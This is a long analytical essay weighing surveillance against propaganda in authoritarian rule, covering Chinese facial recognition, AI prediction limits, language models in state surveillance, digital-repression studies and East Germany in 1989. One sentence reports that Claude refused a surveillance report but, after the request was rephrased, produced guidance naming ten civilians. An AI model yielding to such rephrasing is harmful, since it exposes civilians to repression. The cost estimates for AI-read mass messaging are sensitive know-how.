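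The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% margin of error running from almost no reduction to about half. Adjusting for other differences between prefectures gives similar estimates of 25% to 29%. The effect also appears only when conditions favour unrest. In average weather, an extra standard deviation of police AI was associated with 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. Facial recognition may have reduced surges of unrest without changing its usual level much.

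The weather was effectively random, but prefectures chose whether to buy facial recognition, and those that bought it may have tightened control in other ways at the same time, for example by recruiting informers. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for police hiring and got nearly the same result, but they had no figures for informers.

Protest counts based on news reports could make surveillance look more effective than it is. If police with better surveillance also kept more unrest out of the news, hidden unrest would look like prevented unrest. Beraja and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese censors mostly leave local unrest alone, but this is hard to reconcile with King and colleagues' finding that censors concentrated on social media posts about protests. A better defence is that Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, although censors presumably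 care most about protests. Their counts also closely match those from other sources, such as the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia.

Beraja and colleagues claim that part of the Chinese government's power to coerce now comes from AI, but they say they do not attribute the country's political stability mainly to AI.

### The calibration dilemma

Facial recognition performs a fairly narrow task, checking whether a face in a crowd matches a face on file. Governments also want to predict which citizens will cause trouble next. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI is much worse at this kind of prediction than at matching faces, and always will be.

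A system for identifying future opponents gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also more harmless people, whose treatment may turn them and their families against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

Some researchers give three reasons why better AI will not end surveillance errors. Real opponents are rare, so even an accurate system flags far more harmless people than threats. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and wrongly flags thousands. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, which makes its training data out of date. Finally, officials feed the system misleading data to please their superiors, a problem that dictatorships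 had long before AI.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect. They also think governments gain from exaggerating its powers, since people who believe the system sees everything will censor themselves. They call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Visible mistakes can show people that the system is less capable than the government claims.

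### Mass protests that surveillance did not stop

The main example is China's "zero-covid" policy. For nearly three years, local officials enforced strict lockdowns using an app that gave each person a green, yellow or red health code. The colour could decide whether someone was allowed to travel, enter a public place or even leave home. Some people with red codes went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest during a banking scandal.

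That November, people protested in several cities, many holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to object to. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules, but it also punished some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as "threshold whiplash", in which a government sets its threshold for flagging people too low, angers those it wrongly flags, and then abruptly loosens control.

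The order of events is only weak evidence that the system's errors caused the protests. The codes were supposed to measure infection risk, not disloyalty. The lockdowns deliberately confined healthy people along with sick ones, so a perfectly accurate app would have enforced the same unpopular policy. Turning the depositors' codes red was an abuse of the system, not an error in it.

The protests are better evidence of another limit that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Surveillance designed to pick out individuals is less useful when many people share a grievance and act on it together. Police may be able to recognise thousands of protesters but not arrest them all that night. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that the movement grew over months despite extensive censorship and surveillance.

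After protests against compulsory headscarves began in Iran in 2022, the government installed AI-equipped street cameras to detect women who did not cover their hair, but many continued to defy the rule. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Even with the cameras, the government evidently still needed people willing to shoot. Neither case shows how many smaller protests surveillance had prevented in earlier years, which the Chinese facial recognition study was meant to measure.

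### How far better AI can shrink the dilemma

When opponents are rare, the accuracy of a police list depends heavily on how often the system flags harmless people. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 organise protests, and a system correctly flags 90% of the organisers. If it also flags 1% of everyone else, the police get a list of 900 organisers and about 100,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in a hundred people on the list are organisers. If it wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless people, the list has 900 organisers and about 1,000 others, so nearly half are organisers.

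A stricter threshold alone would not achieve this, since it would also miss more organisers. The police would need a better model, more revealing data or a second check. Suppose the second check is a language model that reads a few years of messages from each person on the longer list, about a million tokens per person. Suppose also that it keeps 90% of the organisers and 1% of the harmless people on the list.

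| System | Organisers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% false positives | 900 | About 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% false positives | 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |
| 1% false positives, then a second check | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% |

At $2 per million tokens, the second check would cost about $200,000. An officer spending a day on each name would need about 460 working years for the longer list and about eight for the shorter one. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that the trade-off remains, because the second check drops 90 organisers. But they go too far when they write that rarity guarantees floods of false alarms, because the number of false alarms depends on the error rate, which can fall.

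The calculation assumes that the two systems make unrelated mistakes, which may make the police look more accurate than they would be. A harmless person, such as a union official or an organiser's sister, may look suspicious in every record. If one in ten of the harmless people on the longer list were like this, about 11,000 would remain after the second check instead of 1,000.

A second check also helps only if people actually carry it out. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied six AI systems in different countries and found that weak compliance by users could make human oversight meaningless. One of the six was Lavender, a system used by the Israeli military. Its users could act on recommendations without significant review, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*.

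A false positive angers people only if it has consequences for them. A harmless person will probably never know that a model read and dismissed their messages. A government can therefore set a low threshold for further reading and a high one for arrest, which gives it fewer reasons to swing between the extremes. Some rulers may also be content to punish harmless people as a warning to others. Steinert's account of East Germany suggests that better information may then lead to fewer arrests.

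Other problems are harder to solve with better models. To know that its error rate is 0.01% rather than 0.1%, a government has to find out which of the people it flagged were harmless, and suspects have a strong incentive to lie. Some future organisers have also not yet decided to act. In Granovetter's model, a protest can depend on one person with a low threshold, who may not decide to join until that morning. The 100 organisers the system missed could still start a protest, although they would have fewer colleagues to work with.

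### What language models add

Language models can judge meaning, which makes them useful to the police as well as to censors. A model can usually distinguish a plan from a joke in a private message, which partly weakens the distinction Anastasopoulos and Lian draw between identifying and predicting. If someone has written to a friend about where to meet before a march, the police have direct evidence of a plan and don't need to infer one from the person's shopping or travel.

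Reading every message people send is also becoming affordable. Suppose 10 million adults each send 50 messages a day, of 20 tokens each. A small model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read them all for about $1,000 a day. At five seconds per message, the same work would take about 87,000 people working eight-hour days, close to the entire full-time staff of the Stasi. But the government needs access to the messages. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read them, so the police would have to hack phones, seize them or ban the app.

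The clearest public evidence of what governments do with language models comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company searched for misuse of its Claude models and described the most notable cases. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) gives the main findings on surveillance:

- In Mali, one consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile phone operators and compiles files on people.
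- A Chinese intelligence office for religious affairs replaced many teams of analysts with a single office, whose AI assistant produced thousands of investigations a month.
- Other Chinese officials used Claude to judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and to choose people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring.
- Iranian users built a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks.

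Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI was making this work cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. None of the surveillance cases involved the company's most powerful models.

Some of the targets were dissidents living abroad. Exiles leave traces on social networks, in public databases and on the websites of their organisations, and following these traces used to require analysts who knew the language. Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital threats, argue that AI can now do part of this work by reconstructing a person's relationships, inferring their politics and working out where they are. anoni.net's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) discusses their commentary on Anthropic's findings.

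The files from Mali and China combine information that the Stasi would have kept on separate index cards. There is less public evidence of governments using language models to read their own citizens' private messages in bulk. The nearest case in Anthropic's report is foreign espionage. Hackers whom the company links to the Russian state took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and copied conversations in bulk. They used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

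Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but this did not always end the surveillance. The Malian government later ran its system locally with other models. According to the Chinese edition of anoni.net's summary, in one domestic case Claude refused to write a surveillance report, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten civilians.

These cases show that officials find the models useful, but not how accurate the files were or whether anyone abandoned a protest because of them. Citizen Lab researchers note that Anthropic did not show that the spying led to physical attacks, and that one company sees only part of the activity. Governments that use open-weight models from the start may leave no trace with any company.

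### Democracies and exports

Democracies also use this kind of surveillance. Sania and colleagues examined six systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that can help a government repress people, such as police access to data collected for other purposes. They chose systems with extensive public documentation, so the study shows that these features are widespread but not how often governments abuse them.

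Police have used the Moscow metro's pay-by-face system to identify people who took part in earlier protests. Russian police first used facial recognition to find demonstrators after protests, but following the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they began to intercept them on their way there, according to The Signal (2023). Indian police have done the same, according to Anna (2026) in *The global net*, a surveillance newsletter.

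In July 2026, Delhi police used facial recognition on students protesting about leaked exam papers. BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* reports that, according to police sources, the system picked out 2,873 people with criminal records. Having a criminal record does not make it a crime to attend a protest, and the system had to scan the rest of the crowd to find them. India's parliament has passed no law on how police may use the technology.

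Readers also can't assess the figure of 2,873 without knowing the database's size and error rate. *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance* (Sinha, 2026) reports that official figures for the database have ranged from 20,000 records to more than 350,000. If any two different people had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, someone not in the database would have about a 2% chance of matching somebody in it if it held 20,000 records, but about a 30% chance if it held 350,000.

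A police database can also do harm by correctly identifying people who should never have been in it. Earlier investigations found that the Delhi database included a category of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", with pictures taken at previous demonstrations. Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Surveillance State Comes to India’s Gen Z Protests* (2026) cites a 2019 newspaper report of a police dataset of "habitual protesters". A former student leader has challenged the surveillance in court, which would be much harder in China. Elsewhere, secrecy makes legal challenges difficult. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* argues that British intelligence agencies probably use AI to map relationships and track movements, and that the government exempts them from many of its rules.

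Exports have helped spread the technology. Beraja and colleagues found 176 foreign deals by the Chinese facial recognition companies they studied. A company became about three times as likely to start exporting after it won a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, so domestic repression may have helped pay for products that other governments then bought. German and Israeli companies have also sold surveillance technology abroad.

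Language models may make such exports less important. The consultant in Mali did not need to buy a finished system from a foreign supplier, and the government could replace the model when it lost access to Claude. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) expect falling costs to bring these tools within reach of states with few trained staff. They report that the average country's score on an index of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they consider AI a big factor. But the index also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation, which do not require AI, so the rise alone can't show how much AI contributed.

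### Evasion

People have found many ways to avoid surveillance. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists painted their faces in patterns meant to confuse facial recognition software. Others use coded language or leave their phones at home. When the Indian authorities cut mobile internet around the Delhi protests, students switched to apps that pass messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. Sinha writes that the movement was still growing, but fears that police will use the data they collected against particular demonstrators in the coming months.

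Each of these methods of evading surveillance makes organising harder. A mask hides a face but draws attention where few people wear one. Someone who leaves a phone at home can't receive a message that the meeting place has changed, and a phone that is switched off before every protest can itself become a clue. Software that combines several sources is harder to fool, since a person who hides from the cameras may still appear in train ticket records.

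Like the code words people use to evade censors, these methods suit small groups better than mass protests, because police can read whatever reaches thousands of strangers. Surveillance may therefore leave committed opponents in place while cutting them off from the public. Mass protests can still happen when anger is so widespread that people hardly need organisers, as in China in 2022.

Courts can help where governments obey them. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin staged a one-person demonstration in Moscow, and the authorities used facial recognition to identify and convict him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that this had violated his rights to private life and free expression (Zalnieriute, 2023). Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, so the ruling matters mostly as a precedent for other European countries.

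### Activists' own use of technology

The government's opponents can use new technology too. Feldstein and Joshi point to Hungary, where people exposed official corruption and built communication channels outside the state-controlled media, which helped unseat a powerful incumbent in an election. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced their leaders from office.

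These examples mainly show the value of phones and social networks, not of AI. The Ash Center's *AI for Democracy Movements* notes that researchers have paid less attention to how AI could strengthen democratic movements than to how governments use it for repression. A small group could use AI to search thousands of leaked contracts for signs of corruption, translate its appeals into minority languages, or check a video before sharing it. These tasks were once slow work for volunteers, as compiling files was for analysts.

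Governments nevertheless start with an advantage, because they can demand records from banks and phone companies, while activists have only what people give them or leak. Activists who use a commercial chatbot also send their plans to a company that might have to hand them over or could cut off their access. They can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but many of the best ones come from Chinese companies, and Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that outsiders cannot easily check such models for bias or hidden restrictions.

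## Whether surveillance mattered more than persuasion

Facial recognition seems to have dampened surges of unrest in China, and Hitler's first radio campaign won over about one in ten of the people who would not otherwise have voted for the Nazis. We can't tell from these results which method did more for the government that used it, because one concerns protest and the other votes. The claim that surveillance mattered more than persuasion could mean that it had a larger effect on what people thought of the government, on whether they protested, or on how long the regime lasted.

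Persuasion has a better record than surveillance of changing opinions. Radio, schoolbooks and television all changed some people's political views, whereas the Stasi's informers mainly left people less trusting and less interested in politics. Surveillance could still have mattered more for preventing protest and keeping governments in power, since a government can do without its citizens' approval if they cannot act against it.

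### Looking for a direct comparison

A direct test would compare the number of protests in places that differed only in how much propaganda and surveillance they had. None of the main studies of radio, informers or facial recognition did this.

Carter and colleagues came closest to testing whether surveillance mattered more than persuasion, with their survey of why Chinese people don't protest. Asked directly, 92% of those unwilling to protest said they supported the government's policies, but in a list experiment, which hides individual answers, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear held them back. The survey can't show how much of this fear comes from surveillance rather than from police and prisons in general, or how much of the support comes from propaganda rather than from rising incomes.

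### What Chinese counties did with better surveillance

Police who know who is organising a protest can arrest them without changing anyone's opinion. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that this knowledge also changes how a dictatorship spends its money. In Xu's theory, a government's opponents include radicals, who organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A ruler who can't tell them apart has to keep the moderates content by funding things that benefit everyone, such as pensions and hospitals, so that the radicals have too few followers. Once surveillance reveals who the radicals are, jailing them is cheaper than funding those benefits.

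Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that began operating in 2003. Its first phase connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. Xu compared how spending changed in the roughly 40 prefectures that had finished this phase by 2005 and the roughly 280 that had not. A later phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

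Spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties where the first phase was complete, depending on the statistical method. For every extra 100 yuan these counties spent on security, their welfare spending grew by about 107 yuan less than elsewhere and their agricultural spending by about 34 yuan less. The counties with cameras recorded about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, which Xu describes as almost a doubling because the average was only 0.13 per county.

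The increase is small in absolute terms, about 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. That fits a policy of arresting a few carefully chosen people, but human rights groups compiled the records and must have missed some cases. The gap between the two groups of counties had closed by 2017. Xu suggests the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or people may have learned to hide.

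The evidence on welfare is less convincing than the evidence on repression. Counties with cameras produced about 12% less cotton and 11% less oilseed than Xu estimates they would have without them. Xu interprets this as a sign that local governments were neglecting farmers. But street cameras are unlikely to have reduced harvests, and the pilot counties may have been turning farmland into suburbs faster than others.

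Xu measured what governments did, not whether protests became rarer. Officials with better information apparently decided that policing people was more worthwhile than pleasing them, and they may have been wrong. They also cut back on welfare, not propaganda, so the study doesn't show that surveillance can replace persuasion. Better surveillance doesn't always lead to more arrests, either. Steinert found fewer political imprisonments in East German counties with more informers.

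In Xu's later experiments, which did look at citizens' behaviour, both digital and in-person surveillance deterred people from taking part in politics (Rutgers University, 2022). Xu expects digital surveillance to spread with little resistance because people find it less intrusive than in-person surveillance. But Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that digital monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely at first, and that this effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their estimates of the risk.

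### Digital repression across dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) looks at protest and survival in dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. It combines six ratings by country experts into an index of digital repression. Only one rating is about monitoring, specifically of social media. The others cover censorship, filtering, shutdowns and state-controlled alternatives to foreign platforms, so the index measures control of information at least as much as surveillance.

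In an average year, a dictatorship had a 58% chance of at least one anti-government protest. When its score on the index rose by one point, a little more than a standard deviation, that chance fell by four to six percentage points. After protests over the 2013 election in Cambodia, for example, the government temporarily blocked Facebook and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, though the government had also used brute force against the protesters.

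By these estimates, a rise of one standard deviation in digital repression corresponds to a fall of roughly 12% to 18% in the odds of a protest during the year. Carter and Carter's studies of state newspapers found that a surge of praise for the government reduced the odds of a protest the next day by 10% to 15%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the effect of praise almost disappeared within a month and a year offers many more chances to protest than a day. But they don't suggest that digital repression deters protest many times better than propaganda.

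The evidence that digital repression helps dictatorships survive is weaker. About 3.7% of the dictatorships collapsed in any given year. Those that scored one point higher on the index were 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse, which would be a reduction of about a third from that rate. But when Frantz and colleagues followed the same regimes over time, increases in digital repression made almost no difference to their chances of survival.

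A likely explanation is that stronger regimes can afford more digital repression. A dictatorship with plenty of money and a loyal police force can buy better monitoring systems, and would probably outlast others even without them. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for national income and technical capacity, but not for police loyalty. It is also possible that digital repression does prolong regimes but 41 collapses were too few to show it. Even the difference between countries was not statistically significant in some of their other models.

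The political scientist Steven Feldstein argues in an article for the United States Institute of Peace that digital tools can transform a government's control where it already has capable security agencies, as in China or Russia, but not where the security forces are less disciplined, as in Bangladesh or Uganda. A government that uses surveillance to identify protest organisers still needs reliable forces to arrest them.

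Governments also seem to use digital tools alongside violence rather than in place of it. Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings tended to increase when digital repression increased. In Egypt, officials used spyware to read dissidents' messages and find out whom they were meeting, which led to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures.

Surveillance affects whom security forces attack. According to the Social Science Research Council, *Repression in the Digital Age* argues that governments that keep the internet running and monitor it can select their targets, while shutdowns coincide with larger-scale, more indiscriminate violence. One reason may be that a government that cuts its opponents' connections also loses a way to identify them.

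### Autocrats who try to look competent

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent dictators have survived mainly by convincing people that they govern well, rather than by coercing them. In this theory, most people judge a ruler by their own living standards and by what they hear in the media. A better-informed minority can recognise an incompetent ruler, so the ruler buys off or censors them. Mass violence would damage the ruler's image.

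To test whether dictators had become less violent, Guriev and Treisman collected records on leaders who took office after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. They compared these leaders by the decade they came to power.

| Share of leaders with | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
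| More than 100 political prisoners in the worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing political prisoners | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

Killings may have fallen even more steeply than recorded, because human rights groups have become better at documenting abuses. The fall also isn't due to civil wars becoming rarer, because it is larger when Guriev and Treisman leave out leaders who faced a civil war.

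After the Tiananmen Square massacre, Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, whom they consider a pioneer of this style of rule, explained it to China's premier, Li Peng. Lee told him that when communist students in Singapore occupied their schools, he had cut off the water and electricity and warned their parents that dysentery would spread, and the students went home. Li Peng replied that China's leaders were "completely inexperienced in these matters".

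The decline in violence is good evidence that rulers found ways to survive without mass killing, but weaker evidence that persuasion took its place, because surveillance can also make violence unnecessary. Guriev and Treisman themselves note that new technology helps governments stop troublemakers before they act. If police detain ten organisers for two days before a march, the figures in the table hardly change.

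Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, one of their main examples, illustrates the problem. In 2004 the government identified several million voters who had tried to remove Chávez from office and distributed their names through the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use computer program. Xu cites research showing that the earnings of people on the list fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. This was selective punishment on a large scale, but it would not appear in counts of killings or prisoners.

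Several of these regimes have since become harsher. Guriev and Treisman acknowledged in 2019 that Turkey might have returned to open dictatorship after the failed coup of 2016, when the government detained tens of thousands of people. Russia is the most important case. Treisman told the American Economic Association in an interview that Putin had become slightly more repressive but still held few political prisoners. According to Meduza's *Putin’s ‘fear dictatorship’* (2023), Guriev and Treisman warned in their book *Spin Dictators*, which they finished before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that Putin was relying more and more on force. Guriev later wrote for Project Syndicate that Putin had given up on looking competent and turned to fear, comprehensive censorship and crude repression, as Venezuela had under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro.

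Persuasion seems to have worked for Putin for about two decades, when he ruled with far fewer political prisoners than most twentieth-century dictators. But these reversals suggest that persuasion depends on a ruler having a tolerable record. When a war goes badly or an economy collapses, a ruler needs other means of control. In 2022, Putin turned to the police and security services, which had existed throughout his rule.

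### Real approval and fear in Russia and China

Popularity may help a dictator survive. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022) notes that autocracies with popular leaders tend to last longer, although a good economy could explain both. It also raises the possibility that people support a leader partly because they think others do, in which case faking popularity could win a leader real support.

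Most of the approval that pollsters record in Russia appears to be genuine. Frye and colleagues ran their list experiments again in June 2022, four months after the invasion. Asked directly, 84% of Russians said they supported Putin, while two types of list gave 63% and 55%. But similar lists understated support for Fidel Castro, which Russians have no obvious reason to hide, by 14 and 31 percentage points. If the lists understated support for Putin by the same amounts, the true figure would be between 77% and 86%. The margins of error are wide, but a large majority probably did support Putin.

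Between June 2021 and June 2022, support for Putin rose from 69% to 84% when pollsters asked directly, and from 48% to 63% in the list experiment that used the same historical leaders both times. Both increases were 15 points. If fear of the police had caused the rise, it should have been much smaller in the list experiment. Propaganda about the war probably contributed, but the ordinary tendency to rally behind a government at war may have contributed too.

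Fear distorts survey answers more in China, but most people there still seem to approve of the government. In Carter and colleagues' list experiments, 65% to 70% supported Xi Jinping, about 65% thought the government worked for the people, and just over half considered China's political system the best they could think of. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects other list experiments, in which 62% to 77% trusted the national government or its leaders. An earlier list experiment found that answers to direct questions were only four points too high.

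University graduates in Carter and colleagues' list experiments were generally 10 to 20 points more supportive than people who had left school early. This runs against Guriev and Treisman's finding that highly educated people in authoritarian states tend to be more critical than others. Carter and colleagues suggest that the new school curriculum may have worked, or that graduates are grateful for a job market that has long favoured them. A list experiment can separate approval from fear, but it can't show whether people approve because of propaganda or because they are better off.

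Between 30% and 50% of Chinese adults don't support Xi or the system. Even 30% would be more than 300 million people, so a government with majority support can still have a very large number of opponents. The range is also close to the 40% who say that fear keeps them from protesting. The two groups may not be the same people, but the figures are consistent with most people being content and fear restraining many of the rest.

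### How surveillance and propaganda reinforce each other

Huang and Chen conclude from Guriev and Treisman's theory that propaganda works best on people who have no other source of information. Surveillance can help keep them in that position. Someone who believes the police read private chats will hesitate before forwarding an article about a corrupt minister. Surveillance probably deters people from sharing news more than from reading it, since the Beijing students who ignored foreign newspapers seem to have been uninterested rather than afraid. But most people hear about a scandal from somebody else, so frightening the few who would pass it on can keep many others uninformed.

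Propaganda can make repression look justified. Guriev and Treisman describe how modern autocrats accuse opposition activists of invented crimes. If neighbours believe that an arrested activist embezzled money, they are less likely to be angry about the arrest, and anger among friends and colleagues seems to have brought some East German counties into the 1989 protests sooner. Surveillance also gives propagandists material, since a few genuine bank records or private messages can make a false charge much more believable.

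When methods work together like this, it may be impossible to say how much each contributed. Suppose 1,000 people in a city would join a protest if the government did nothing, and the protest will keep growing if at least 400 turn up. Propaganda persuades half of the 1,000 that the government deserves a chance, and surveillance frightens off half of those who are still willing. Either method alone would leave 500 protesters, enough for the protest to grow, but together they leave 250, and it fails. Since the protest would have succeeded if either method had been missing, the propagandists and the secret police could each claim to have prevented it.

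### The version of the claim that the evidence supports

The evidence does not show that surveillance generally mattered more than persuasion. Surveillance did little to improve people's opinions of the regime, and the only estimate here that tracks the same regimes over time shows no effect of digital repression on their survival. Despite its many informers, East Germany collapsed within weeks once the protest crowds were large enough.

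The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that surveillance probably does more than persuasion to stop committed opponents from organising, provided that the government also has police who will act on the information. Propaganda tends to leave firm opponents unmoved or make them angrier, but police can use surveillance to find and imprison organisers, which keeps them from leading protests whatever they believe. The Chinese facial recognition study is the best evidence that this reduces unrest, and Xu's prisoner figures suggest that it does so through imprisonment.

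That advantage depends on how many opponents there are. If a city has 20 people able and willing to organise a protest, the police can watch them all, and arresting them may be enough to prevent one. If most of the city has turned against the government, new organisers will replace those arrested faster than the police can identify them. A ruler who keeps the majority content, through propaganda or real achievements, therefore makes the secret police's job much easier.

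## Rulers' dependence on loyal staff and honest information

Propaganda and surveillance can keep many people from protesting, but if a large crowd gathers anyway, a ruler needs people who will obey an order to disperse it. A ruler also needs warning of unrest, and fear makes that harder to get because it leads citizens to hide their opinions and officials to hide bad news. The East German government had trouble getting both obedience and honest information in autumn 1989, despite its informers and its monopoly on domestic media.

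### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

Protesters had been gathering in Leipzig on Mondays since early September. After more protests around the country's fortieth anniversary on 7 October, the government decided to end them and openly threatened to use firearms. *9 October in Leipzig* reports that people were warned at work and school that morning to stay out of the city centre, and that rumours spread of tanks and an order to shoot. Hospitals had stocked up on blood and cancelled staff leave, Rappler (2014) reports, and the Stasi expected 30,000 protesters.

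On October 9, 1989, at least 70,000 people came to demonstrate in Leipzig. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* puts the security forces waiting for them at 8,000. The city's police chief suggested a retreat. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party secretary, could not reach the East German leader, Erich Honecker, by telephone and, without consulting him, revoked the order to intervene, according to the museum. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m., and a week later 120,000 people marched. Egon Krenz, who replaced Honecker that month, later claimed credit for the decision to revoke the order.

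The size of the crowd was one reason for the retreat, and local leaders seem to have been unwilling to cause a massacre. They also had reason to doubt the loyalty of their own forces. The party had armed factory workers as a militia to put down revolts, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Tensions Ease in East Germany* reported that a militia leader expressed qualified sympathy with the protesters that October. Many militia members took up the protesters' chant of "We are the people", according to Chronik der Wende's *Combat Groups*. Since nobody gave a final order to attack, we can't know how many would have obeyed one.

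Four months earlier, Chinese soldiers had obeyed orders to fire on protesters in Beijing, and their government survived. China and East Germany also differed in other ways. In particular, Soviet troops had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but by 1989 the East German government could no longer count on them.

### The Berlin Wall, 9 November 1989

*The Surprising Human Factors Behind the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Sarotte, 2018) describes how one officer's disobedience opened the Wall a month after Leipzig. On the evening of 9 November, an official bungled the announcement of new travel rules on live television, and thousands of viewers went to the border to see whether they could cross. At the Bornholmer Street checkpoint, Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer, had about 60 armed men but no instructions.

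Jäger telephoned for orders about 30 times that night and kept hearing that nothing had changed. His superior secretly let him listen to a conference call, and he heard another officer ask whether Jäger could assess the situation realistically or was "simply a coward". Shortly before 11.30 p.m., with tens of thousands of people outside, Jäger announced that he was ending all controls. His superior disagreed, but Jäger had the gate opened anyway.

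Jäger had served loyally for 25 years. He also feared, wrongly, that he was dying of cancer, and felt he had little to lose. Other Stasi officers later recalled that they had been keen to shoot, so someone else on duty that night could have opened fire. Better surveillance would hardly have helped Jäger's superiors, because they had an accurate report from their own officer at the scene and did not believe it.

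### How much defection matters

*Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) counts security forces as defecting if they change sides, desert or stand idly by, which would include much of what happened in 1989. It reports that defection substantially increases a nonviolent campaign's chance of success, and that nonviolent tactics are much more likely than violent ones to cause it. Soldiers can put down their weapons fairly safely in front of a peaceful crowd, but they have to defend themselves against armed rebels.

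The evidence on what causes defection is less settled. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) call it limited and mixed, partly because earlier studies grouped different kinds of disloyalty together. When Dahl and colleagues separated these kinds, they found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to trigger large-scale shifts of loyalty. It is also hard to tell how much defection contributes to a campaign's success. Soldiers who expect a government to fall have good reason to abandon it, so some defections result from the opposition's success rather than cause it.

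### Guards who could become rivals

A ruler who depends on soldiers to put down revolts has to give them weapons and resources. Building a large, well-armed and well-paid force can reduce the risk of defection, but its commanders may then be strong enough to make demands or stage a coup. The political scientist Milan Svolik made this problem central to the study of dictatorship.

Sheena Chestnut Greitens, another political scientist, argued that rulers design their secret police around whichever they fear more, a popular revolt or a coup. *The bureaucratic politics of authoritarian repression* (Thomson, 2023) summarises this line of research. Rulers who mainly fear a revolt tend to build one large agency that recruits from all of society, which helps it gather information and coordinate. Those who mainly fear a coup tend to divide the work among several agencies and recruit only from groups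 they trust. These agencies are less able to conspire, but they share less information and have fewer contacts among the people they watch.

Some ways of dividing security forces do seem to keep them loyal. Peace Science Digest summarises a study of countries facing violent or nonviolent opposition campaigns. In an average country, the likelihood of defection was 76% when security forces had little specialised division of labour and 14% when they had a moderate amount. The study measured specialisation, such as having separate riot police and border guards, not the effect of setting two spy agencies against each other. Countries that can afford specialised forces may also pay them better, which could explain some of the difference.

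Thomson studied a smaller change, within a single agency. In 1975 Poland's communist leadership replaced the country's 17 administrative districts with 49 smaller ones, mainly to weaken regional party bosses. The secret police needed an office in each new district, so the number of senior regional posts roughly tripled. Superiors judged officers partly by how many informers they had registered. Ambitious officers now had more promotions to compete for and more rivals nearby.

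The reform caused confusion at first, and informer numbers fell. They then grew faster in the areas the government had divided. After 1975 those areas averaged 1,132 informers, compared with an estimated 773 in undivided ones. The effect was about as large as that of the strikes and riots of June 1976, which also led the police to recruit more informers. However, the comparison relies on only three undivided districts, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Thomson adjusted for population.

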